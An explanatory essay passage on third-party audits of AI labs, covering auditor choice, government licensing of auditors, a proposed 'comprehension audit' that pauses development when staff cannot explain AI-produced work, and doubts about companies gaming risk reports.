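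A law that requires a lab to undergo an audit does not by itself require it to follow the auditor's advice. If the lab disputes the findings, regulators, investors and customers have to decide whom to believe, and an adverse report from an auditor with a reputation for honesty could be very damaging. A lab that can choose its auditor might therefore prefer one respectable enough to satisfy the law but unlikely to write such a report.

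One way to prevent this is to let governments decide who is qualified. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses a proposal for government-licensed private bodies to check whether developers comply with the rules. It also describes a voluntary standard that evaluators can use to show that they had enough independence and access. A licence lets a little-known group prove its competence without first building a reputation among safety researchers. It also makes the opinion of licensing officials matter more, and they may value size and corporate auditing experience above the respect of specialists.

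Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit whose consequences the lab accepts in advance. An auditor would ask staff to explain, without help from AI, work that AI had largely done for them. If they could not, development that depended on the work would stop until they had fixed the problem, although they could appeal. The auditor would then not have to persuade an executive that a particular failure justified a delay. Labs could still argue that the auditor had misunderstood the answers, so the auditor's technical reputation would matter most in an appeal.

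Mowshowitz supports compulsory audits of risk reports but asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that a law could define the reports so that a determined company couldn't game them. He notes that Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with California law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. An auditor who checks only the framework written for the law could certify that a lab had complied without examining the decisions that worry safety researchers most.

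An audit law would not give critics a right of entry unless they were appointed as auditors, but they could send their evidence to an auditor with access to the records needed to check it. The auditor might then consider a specific, testable claim from a little-known researcher whom the lab would have ignored.
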